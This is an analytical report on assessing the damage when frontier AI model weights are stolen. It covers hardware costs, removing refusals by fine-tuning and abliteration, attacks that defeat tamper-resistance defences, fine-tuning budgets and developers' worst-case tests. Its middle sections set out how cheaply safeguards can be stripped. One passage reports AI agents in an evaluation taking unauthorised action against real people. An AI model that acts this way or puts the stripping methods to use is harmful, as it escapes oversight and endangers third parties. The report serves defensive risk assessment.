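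The figure of 200 assumes software tuned for both the model and the chip. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, the H200 processes only 70 tokens per second running K3, input included, while the newer GB300 processes 11,814. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes much of this gap to missing software rather than to the older hardware, because nobody had written the tuned kernels that K3 needs on the H200's generation of chips. A stolen model with an unusual design would have the same problem until the thief's engineers wrote the kernels themselves.

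### What the smallest setup costs

In 2026, GMI Cloud charges $2.60 an hour to rent an H200, so sixteen cost about $42 an hour, $1,000 a day or $30,000 a month. A thief willing to round the weights to four bits could pay less. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) lists rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour for a B300, so a server of eight costs $18 to $24 an hour.

The best public evidence on purchase prices comes from smuggling cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects allegations about chips that sellers diverted to China in 2024 and 2025, with prices for some of them. At manufacturers' prices, the H100-class chips cost about $25,000 each, and a mixture of H100-class and newer chips averages about $31,000 each, so 16 would cost $400,000 to $500,000. Buyers on China's grey market paid around $50,000 per chip, or $800,000 for 16. These prices are a year or two old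 but should still be the right order of magnitude.

A small renter may get little output for the money, as Hyperstack's experiment shows. Hyperstack rented 32 H100s on four machines for $64 an hour and had K3 answering requests within an hour, at a total cost of $55. But the model generated only 5.8 tokens per second for one user, and 14 in total for four simultaneous users. At the latter rate, a million tokens of output would cost about $1,270. The machines were linked by ordinary Ethernet, the chips could not multiply four-bit numbers directly, and Hyperstack had left speculative decoding off. All of this can be improved, but a thief who rents whatever is available under a false name may start with a similar system.

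A single copy can also run more cheaply on a server that keeps most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is slow but cheap. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 can run at nearly 20 tokens per second on such a server, with one consumer graphics card and a total cost of about $10,000. The example model has more active parameters, so it would run at perhaps 7 tokens per second on a similar but larger machine, or about 600,000 tokens a day. An assessor who assumes that the thief needs a data centre could therefore miss a thief who wants only a few answers.

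### From speed to work

The amount of text a task takes varies widely. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports that in the firm's tests the model takes about 7 minutes per task at the fastest of eight hosting companies and about 22 at the third fastest. At the 55 to 60 tokens per second that GMI Cloud gives for this model, those times would mean some tens of thousands of tokens per task. A job that would take a skilled person a day or more needs far more tokens, because the agent reads files and retries when an attempt fails.

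The table assumes that a long agent task takes 1 million output tokens and that a heavy task, in which the thief runs many attempts in parallel and keeps the best one, takes 100 million. It uses an output of 460 tokens per second for the whole set of 16 H200s, and 200 tokens per second per chip for larger sets. The rent is $2.60 per chip-hour throughout, though nobody could rent 200,000 chips at a list price.

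| Accelerators | Output tokens per day | Long tasks per day | Heavy tasks per day | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 40 | 0.4 | $1,000 |
| 2,000 | 35 billion | 35,000 | 350 | $125,000 |
| 200,000 | 3.5 trillion | 3.5 million | 35,000 | $12.5 million |

A thief with 16 accelerators (two servers) can run 36 agents around the clock, each taking about 22 hours to finish a long task. With 2,000 accelerators, it can run about 30,000 agents. Each task also costs less on the larger system, where a million tokens cost about $3.60, compared with about $25 on 16 accelerators. RAND's figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5 per million, is about right for an organisation that can run a large system well, but about five times too low for a thief with two servers.

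The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way. The largest uncertainty is in the assumed number of tokens per task, which the developer can replace with data from its own agents.

### Who has that many accelerators

Almost anyone with money can get 16 chips. The sellers in Epoch AI's collection include a college student with six and a merchant in Shenzhen with 60. A criminal group, a small company or a university laboratory could rent or buy two servers without attracting much attention.

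A mid-sized company or a government agency could have 2,000 chips. DeepSeek ran its whole public service on about 1,800 in early 2025, at the height of its sudden fame. One order in Epoch AI's collection was for 2,400 chips, which cost $120 million and went to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was big enough that Nvidia sent people to inspect the installation. Renting 2,000 H200s for a year would cost about $46 million, which a state's intelligence service could afford but most criminals could not.

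Only the largest technology companies, and states that can call on them, have 200,000 chips. Shan and colleagues estimate that a B200 needs 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's power. At that rate, 200,000 chips need more than 400 megawatts, which is hard to hide, while 2,000 need about 4 megawatts and 16 need less than 40 kilowatts.

Estimates of China's holdings count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, arrives at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of a world total of about 20 million. It breaks the estimate down by source:

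| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies, mainly Huawei | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

ChinaTalk later published a separate estimate by a different writer, who started from the needs of China's AI models and reached nearly the same total. The breakdown is much less certain than the total. For smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These counts go up to about the end of 2025, so the figures are now higher. Domestic production probably hasn't raised them much, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

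Arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how well a country could run a stolen model, because the limits are memory and bandwidth. Before April 2025, Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but reads its memory fast. ChinaTalk counts all of them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although it calls a single H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. It is uncertain, however, whether Huawei's chips perform as advertised. A thief who put stolen weights on rented machines in Malaysia would also risk discovery by the machines' operator.

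The Chinese government would therefore have enough hardware to run the model if it wanted to. Two hundred thousand H100-equivalents are about 7% of ChinaTalk's total for China. A few thousand would be easy to find, but Chinese companies already use these chips to train and serve their own models, so to get 200,000 the government would have to decide whose work to interrupt. An assessor should not assume that the thief could use all of a country's chips, especially in the first weeks.

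If the thief publishes the files, companies with large data centres would mostly avoid them for legal reasons. But thousands of people could each put together 16 accelerators, and nobody would know how many had done so.

### Does expensive inference protect the developer?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that stolen weights may be worth less than people assume. Developers used to improve their models mainly by training them with more computing power, so a thief who copied the weights got the benefit of that spending for free. Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models reason for longer on each task, and whoever runs the model, including a thief, pays for that extra computing every time.

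Ord considers a case in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the inference spent on each task grows a hundredfold. The thief then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which was falling about fourfold each year as methods and chips improved, and still has to pay for inference. If the thief wants to use the model as widely as the leading developers use theirs, inference will cost far more than the training it avoided. The number of copies anyone can run on a given set of chips also falls by a factor of 100.

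His rule of thumb is that ten times more inference improves a model about as much as five times more training (0.7 of an order of magnitude). By this rule, a thief who has the developer's weights but can run only a hundredth as much inference per task gets the performance of a model trained with about a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

The costs above partly support this. Renting 2,000 accelerators for two years costs more than the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, and renting 200,000 would exceed that within a week. But renting 16 accelerators costs about $365,000 a year, a trivial price for a frontier model.

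The premise that training would stall has not held up well. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, had 671 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has four times as many in total and nearly three times as many active per token. Size is only a rough guide to training cost, but these developers evidently still thought larger models were worth training.

Ord also discusses a second possibility, in which developers spend the extra inference during training. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers directly, and repeat the process. He does not apply this to theft, but it is fairly clear that a thief would get the results of that reasoning in the weights without having to run the inference. Developers can use both approaches at once, so the assessor should ask how much worse the stolen model performs when it has little time to reason. The developer can answer that from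 its own tests.

How well Ord's argument holds depends on what the thief wants to do. Some uses need few runs because one success is enough. Suppose a thief wants a single serious flaw in a widely used program, and the model finds one in every thousand tasks of a million tokens each. Processing that billion tokens would take 25 days on 16 accelerators, with about $25,000 in rent, or about 40 minutes on 2,000. Expensive inference would delay a thief with only 16 accelerators, giving the program's makers time to find the flaw themselves, but it wouldn't prevent the attack. If each attempt took 100 million tokens, the same thief would need almost seven years, and Ord's argument would hold. The assessor therefore needs to know how often the model succeeds per million tokens, and on which kinds of target.

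Fraud and propaganda campaigns need little computing, even when they send many messages. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the computing needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns on the scale of historical cases, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2017, would have been enough for every campaign he simulated, and they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. He concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough for the job. The thief would need a frontier model only if they are not, and the example model would still need only a few servers.

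Mass surveillance would probably need an enormous number of runs. Suppose a security service wants the model to read 5,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million people, or 500 billion tokens a day. Reading a token takes less accelerator time than writing one, because accelerators can process many input tokens in each pass through the weights. Scaled to the example model, and excluding text whose results the system had already stored, DeepSeek's figures imply about 1,500 input tokens per second per accelerator. At that rate, the service would need about 4,000 accelerators. With 16, it could cover only 400,000 people.

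But the service has no reason to use its best model on every message. A small open-weight model could sort them first. If it forwarded 1% of them, the stolen model would need about 40 accelerators. The cost of inference is a weak protection when a thief can divide the work this way.

A shortage of chips is a much stronger safeguard against automated AI research, where more agents and longer reasoning both bring further gains. The agents also need chips for their experiments, in addition to those that run the stolen model. A company with 2,000 chips could run 30,000 research agents, but would then have no chips left for experiments. If it used a tenth of its chips to run agents, it would have 3,000 agents sharing the other 1,800 chips for experiments. A thief with few chips therefore gains little AI research from the stolen model, while a state that can assemble 200,000 gains a great deal.

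## How easily can the safeguards be removed, and what does retraining cost?

The thief's hardware limits how much work the model can do, and the safeguards limit which kinds of work. Some safeguards run outside the weights, so they are gone as soon as the thief starts the model on its own machines. Others are in the weights. For those, the assessor has to distinguish getting the model to use abilities it already has, which is cheap, from giving it abilities it lacks, which can be difficult even for a thief with plenty of hardware.

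### Which safeguards travel with the weights

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) divides safeguards into four kinds, which differ in how much control the developer needs over the environment where the model runs. The table applies this division to Anthropic's protections.

| Kind of safeguard | Example at Anthropic | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on access | Mythos 5 by invitation only; account checks | Gone |
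| Control of inputs and outputs | Blocking filters around Fable 5; monitoring of use | Gone |
| Trained behaviour | Refusals | In the copy until the thief removes them |
| Limits on knowledge | Filtering of the training data | In the copy; the thief has to supply what is missing |

The last row is the hardest to fill in from outside. By the summer of 2025, several developers, including Anthropic, had mentioned filtering their training data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that none of them gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked. After a theft, the developer would have to give the assessor those details.

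Some safeguards that sound like part of the model are external to it. For example, a detector that reads the model's internal activity for signs of misuse is a separate program, so the thief doesn't have to run it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published weights, but "potentially without any of the mitigations". A company that plans to publish a model can first filter the training data and test what happens when somebody tampers with the weights, but one that expects to keep control of its model may have relied on external filters instead.

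A thief can also keep rewording a request for help with an attack without risking the loss of an account, as a customer would, and rewording often works. *Guardrails Under Test* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2026), by Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, describes a test of 27 models in which each model got one attempt at each request. Changing only the stated reason, from an openly harmful purpose to research, raised the share of requests that the models complied with from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. For some purposes, then, a thief may not need to remove the safeguards.

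Claude was among the safest models in that test. But a public service's refusal rate can include requests blocked by external filters, so the model may refuse less often when run without them.

### Removing the refusals

Refusal training mostly changes whether a model uses its knowledge to answer dangerous requests, and leaves the knowledge in place. The two common ways to undo it are fine-tuning on examples in which the model complies, and abliteration, which changes the weights directly and needs no training.

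In 2023, researchers removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the developer's own paid service, for a few dollars. Another group spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. Hadley cites both results, which are old by the standards of the field, and adds that people have since removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of their release.

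Dombrowski and colleagues measured what a model still knows after its safeguards are removed. They asked Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, for help with biological weapons. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests. After fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, or after abliteration, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of related biology hardly changed, staying at about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest.

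The researchers multiply the two figures to get what they call effective dangerous capability. A model that answers 85% of the questions correctly but complies with only 5% of requests scores 0.04. If it complies with 95%, it scores 0.81. The measure is crude, as they acknowledge, because answering harmless exam questions is not the same as guiding somebody through a weapons project. But it shows why a developer's test results for the released model can badly underestimate the danger of a stolen one. The score rose with size in the stripped models but stayed roughly constant in the originals, where better refusals offset the larger models' greater knowledge.

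The fine-tuned models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals on harmless trivia questions, though the loss was smaller in the larger models. Abliteration caused no material loss, but the researchers could not try it on the 405-billion-parameter model.

A careless thief can damage the model much more than that. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 variations of each attack. It scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. The highest-scoring attack on one model cut its result on a general test of knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%, which would make it useless for most purposes. But every model also had at least one successful attack, scoring above 0.74, that reduced its result on the general test by no more than a tenth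 of the original. So a thief can avoid most of the loss, but has to try many variations and test each one.

Larger models do not seem to be harder to strip of their safeguards. In a smaller set of trials by Hossain and colleagues, safeguards were about as easy to remove from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model as from their 8-billion-parameter relatives, or easier. Hadley reports that researchers have selectively removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, half as many as the example model. In July 2026 he wrote that nobody outside Moonshot could say how well the refusals of its successor, K3, would hold up. By his account, K3 had few refusals to remove for exploit development, since its safety training did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits when the British and American AI testing institutes evaluated it.

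Newer models might be harder to strip of their safeguards, because developers know about these methods. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested this by comparing four recent open-weight models with their predecessors. It measured the share of harmful requests that each model still refused after an attempt to remove its safeguards. The table shows the newer model's share minus its predecessor's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model kept more of its refusals.

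| Newer model | After abliteration (average of three versions) | After an alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 4 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

Only Qwen became clearly more resistant to both methods. Olmo resisted abliteration far better than its predecessor did, but resisted the alternative slightly less well. A thief can try both methods and keep the better result, so hardening a model against only one gives little protection.

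Abliteration can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and abliterated models from two families on harmless decisions, which the originals never refused in 10,800 attempts. In both families, the abliterated models were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, although the same people had abliterated both with the same method. These changes may not matter to a thief who wants a list of software flaws, but they might matter to one who leaves agents working unsupervised for a day, since an agent that is too optimistic about its own progress wastes a lot of computing.

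None of these experiments used a closed frontier model, and the leading developers may train refusals more thoroughly than the makers of the tested models did. But the results were consistent across many model families and sizes. Until the developer has tried removing the refusals from its own copy, the assessor should assume that they can be removed and that the model will keep nearly all its ability.

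### The computing power for fine-tuning

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six. The program first runs the model forwards, at the usual cost of two. It then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, which costs about four more. This gives:

> operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

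The example model has 100 billion active parameters, so fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Well-tuned training software might achieve 40% of that, and the job would then take 15,000 seconds on one chip, or about four accelerator-hours.

The 40% is optimistic for a newcomer. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, which by the formula takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, they would have needed nine accelerator-hours. They used two H200s for about 17 hours, or 34 accelerator-hours, which is only 10% of peak speed. The table therefore gives figures for the example model at both 40% and 10%, with rent still at $2.60 an hour.

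| Training tokens | Operations | Accelerator-hours at 40% | Accelerator-hours at 10% | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | 17 | $11 to $43 |
| 300 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 125 | 500 | $325 to $1,300 |
| 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 420 | 1,700 | $1,100 to $4,300 |

Ten million tokens is more than enough to remove refusals. It covers 10,000 examples of a thousand tokens each, and Dombrowski and colleagues used a few dozen. A thief who copied Hossain and colleagues' search and ran 40 variations at 10 million tokens each would pay only about $430 to $1,700, plus the cost of testing the results. Abliteration costs even less, because the thief only has to run the model without training it.

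### The memory for fine-tuning

Memory is the larger obstacle. Retraining all the weights in the usual way requires the accelerators to hold about 16 bytes for every parameter. Two bytes store the weight and two store its gradient, a number giving the direction in which to adjust the weight. Four store a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding doesn't erase very small adjustments. The last eight store two running averages of past gradients, which the training program uses to choose the size of each adjustment.

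For the example model this comes to 32 terabytes, sixteen times the size of the stolen files. As with inference, all 2 trillion parameters count, not just the active ones, because the program may have to adjust any of them. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs about 230 of them, plus more to hold the intermediate results of the calculation. Renting 230 would cost about $600 an hour, which isn't much for a job lasting a few hours, but it would be harder to get 29 servers with fast connections between them under a false name than to get two.

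The thief can avoid most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, an extra set of weights whose output is added to the model's own. Only the add-on needs 16 bytes per parameter, so one with 2 billion parameters, a thousandth of the model's size, takes 32 gigabytes instead of the 32 terabytes for the whole model. The accelerators still have to hold the 2 terabytes of original weights and some intermediate results, so a thief would probably need three or four servers of eight H200s instead of 29. The amount of computation also falls by about a third, because the program doesn't have to compute adjustments for the original weights.

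Training an add-on is cheaper than retraining all the weights and removes refusals almost as well. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average scores were 0.81 for the add-on and 0.82 for full retraining. A thief with enough hardware to run the model comfortably can therefore remove its refusals on the same machines.

Software may delay the thief longer than hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit could remove the safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on eight H100s. It did not support training across several servers or models stored at reduced precision, so they had to write separate code, using one byte per parameter, to fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter model. A thief with the example model would need code that supports both multi-server training and reduced precision, for an architecture that public training programs may not support. The stolen inference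 software might not help, because inference does not require the gradient calculations that training does.

If the thief publishes the files, only one recipient has to solve these problems. Hadley notes that versions of open-weight models with the safeguards removed circulate as freely as the originals, on the same public sites.

### Abilities the model doesn't have

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that harmful fine-tuning often only removes a model's refusals, because the model learned the harmful knowledge in its original training. If it didn't, the thief has to find good training material and someone who can judge whether the result is correct.

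O'Brien and colleagues tried to put thieves in that position by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could help in making weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model then checked some of these and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

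The filtered models still did poorly on the missing biology after 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Defences that developers add after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps, and some within a few dozen. No other defence against retraining has a result close to that of data filtering.

The barrier is still modest in absolute terms. Renting two H200s for 17 hours costs about $90, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They argue that the thief's main difficulty would be getting the training text. The collection they used has about 24,000 documents, and its creators spent over $200,000 making it along with related collections and tests. It covers only fairly harmless material, as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Assembling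 text that teaches somebody to make a weapon would require rarer experts, whom a state's weapons programme has but a criminal group usually doesn't. However, nobody knows how good the text has to be.

A thief can also put the missing information into the prompt instead of retraining the model. The filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could have read it without the model's help. That is reasonable when the thief needs a single fact, but less so when a frontier model might combine a hundred papers in a way the thief couldn't.

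A technique called circuit breaking fills this gap temporarily. The developer applies it after the main training to scramble the model's internal processing of chosen subjects. It stopped the models from using the passages, but soon failed under fine-tuning, even on harmless encyclopedia text. Fine-tuning the models and also supplying the passages defeated every combination of defences. The researchers also tried to teach a model false biology to make it harder to correct, but this didn't work and often increased the model's score on the tests of dangerous knowledge.

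There are two strong reasons to doubt that the experiment's results would hold for frontier models. First, the example model has almost 300 times as many parameters as the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained, and a model that understands the rest of biology well may need far less text to learn what was filtered out, or may be able to infer some of it. Second, filtering suits subjects that a developer can remove cleanly. It is hard to see how a company could remove the knowledge needed to attack software from a model it sells for programming. Bengio and colleagues say filtering is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later, but warn that it may also affect useful abilities.

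Teaching a model a skill, unlike teaching it facts, requires practice on realistic tasks and a reliable way to grade its attempts. A model that loses track halfway through a long intrusion would need this kind of training, and developers spend heavily on building the tasks. A rival AI company would already have them, but most other thieves would be limited to roughly the abilities already in the stolen weights. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its own open-weight models is some evidence for this, since Bengio and colleagues report that the altered versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability.

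The assessor should ask the developer for two lists: what the model can do but is trained to refuse, and what it can't do because the developer kept the necessary knowledge out. The thief can cheaply get everything on the first list, but how much it can get from the second depends on who the thief is.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before the main training. For a model that already exists, researchers have proposed extra training that makes the refusals harder to remove. The best-known method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive them. With a newer method, SEAM, fine-tuning the model on harmful material is supposed to ruin its general abilities.

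Kuo and colleagues got past both SEAM and TAR without any fine-tuning. They applied abliteration to versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how often each version gave a harmful answer before and after. On one set of requests, the rate rose from 5% to 97% for the ordinary model, from 0% to 96% for the SEAM version and from 4% to 62% for the TAR version. The TAR version's rates after the attack were lower on the other two sets, at 26% and 33%.

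These figures somewhat overstate how easy the attack is, because the researchers counted a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the stripped model answered it. But using only ten variants, picked in advance, kept 85% of the success on average and would be little trouble for a thief. Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence that trains the model against abliteration and can be added to the others. It reduced the success of such attacks by only 10 to 20%.

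TAR got better results because it damaged the model's general abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that the TAR version of a Llama model scored about 18% on their general test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it came from wrong answers, and a developer could not sell a frontier model with that kind of damage.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven such defences, and none withstood their attacks. One of them, Booster, worked well against a deliberately weak attack that used few training steps and very little harmful material, cutting one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company that sells fine-tuning and can inspect what its customers upload. Against full-strength attacks, the scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. The developers of these defences have often reported that they last for thousands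 or tens of thousands of steps, but according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, they last for several hundred when other people attack them. For the example model, several hundred steps of the size that O'Brien and colleagues used would take about the amount of computing shown in the first row of the table above.

A developer's claim that its model is tamper-resistant should barely change the assessor's estimate unless outsiders have attacked the model at full strength, both with and without retraining it.

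### Locking the weights to the hardware

A hardware lock would work earlier, by preventing the thief from running the copy. In confidential computing, the developer stores the weights encrypted, and only a protected part of the accelerator can decrypt them. A thief who copied the stored files would have 2 terabytes of data they couldn't read. A secure weight module would go further by keeping the weights inside a tamper-resistant device.

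*AI Security Priorities*, an agenda by industry leaders, officials and experts, ranks confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof weight module eighth among the most important areas for work on AI security. The agenda calls for engineers to design and build the module. Neither protection therefore has a record comparable to the 10,000 steps that data filtering withstood, so an assessor can't estimate how many days either would delay a thief.

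A lock would also have gaps. Researchers have to train, test and modify the model, and a thief could steal it from any machine that holds it unencrypted for that work. An insider who can authorise decryption or an intruder who steals the keys could also get around the lock. Once the thief has the unencrypted weights, nothing in them prevents the model from running on other hardware. Chips could in principle check for permission before running a large model, but this would only affect chips that have the check, and a state with its own chip industry could use chips without it.

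Encryption matters to the damage assessment mainly for the inventory of what was stolen. If the stolen files were encrypted, investigators need to find out where the keys were and whether the intruder could have reached them. If the keys were out of reach, the thief may be unable to run the model.

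## What can the developer learn by testing its own copy?

A developer still has the same weights as the thief, so it can try the same things, even though it can't watch what the thief does. It can run the model without external safeguards, remove the refusals and measure what the model does. The developer also starts ahead of the thief because it has working software, staff who know the model, and often an internal version that doesn't refuse requests.

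The developer of a released model will already have done some of this testing and published part of it in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. But those tests are meant to inform the decision to release the model, and their scores can mislead someone assessing the damage from a theft. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons. The model answered 63% correctly, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as its expert standard. OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, which counts every refusal and evasive answer as correct. Together, the two scores imply that the model withheld 16 answers and got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. A stolen copy that no longer refused would probably score about 86% on the full test, above the expert standard.

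### Setting up the test

The tester first needs the exact version that the thief took. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, ran two versions of Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to prove that the later version was better at this exercise, but the later version also solved a simulation of an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

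Next, the tester removes the model's refusals, or takes an internal version trained without them. The tester then uses harmless tasks to check that the model still works as well as before, because a damaged copy would lead the tester to underestimate what the thief can do. Finally, the tester connects the model to the best agent software the thief could have. That includes at least public software, and the developer's own if the thief took that too.

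The test should use as much computing power as the thief is assumed to have. On its harder hacking exercises, the AI Security Institute allows a model up to 50 million tokens per attempt. If nearly all of those were output, one attempt would take a thief with 16 accelerators more than a day, while a thief with 2,000 could make about 700 attempts a day. If the assessor records successes per million tokens, rather than a single pass or fail, the result can be applied to a thief with any number of accelerators.

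If the thief could train models, the tester also fine-tunes the copy for the use the assessor fears most. Finally, the tester runs the best open-weight model on the same tasks to measure how much capability the stolen model adds. The AI Security Institute has done a simple version of this comparison. It gave open and closed models the same 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

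Such tests can themselves do damage. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation, with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A developer testing in a hurry after a theft should keep the model off the internet. But the thief could give the stolen model internet access, so the developer's test scores may be too low.

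### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The fullest public example of such a test is OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. A developer can't recall published or stolen weights, so OpenAI faced nearly the same question as someone assessing the damage from a theft.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with expert engineers, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. At $2.60 an hour each, even one million dollars would rent 2,000 accelerators for eight days, or 16 for nearly three years. This attacker is therefore more like a state or a company than a small criminal group.

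The researchers fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts tasks many times and the training program adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought its refusals close to zero without lowering its score on general science questions. They also trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

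For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web as it worked and gave it questions from public and private collections. In early trials, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3, a stronger closed model, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find the errors.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by very little. In four further tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit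 that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Some of the improvement came from removing refusals. On one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts.

Training for hacking achieved much less. It used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and on a separate, harder set of professional puzzles the improvement was within the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals did not help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and web searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had general causes: it misjudged time limits, misused its tools or gave up on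 good approaches too soon.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

An assessor shouldn't copy the study's comparison with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model and tested the others as released, which understates what an attacker could already do with those other models. This was a cautious error for OpenAI, because it made publishing gpt-oss seem to add more to attackers' capabilities than it did, but after a theft it would lead the assessor to overestimate the damage.

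The study may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI had removed about half of several biology datasets from the original training data, and the researchers didn't try adding the missing text back. They had some evidence that this wouldn't have helped much, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model that OpenAI had trained without those cuts.

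### Hacking tests in 2026

The gpt-oss study is a poor guide to how well a current model can hack. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for three newer OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute's earlier networks contained a deliberate weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had none, and it had stronger security controls, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

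| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to the institute, both successful models did original research during the attack: they tested their own guesses about how the network worked, and wrote or fixed software when they needed it. Models attacking its earlier networks had not worked this way. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

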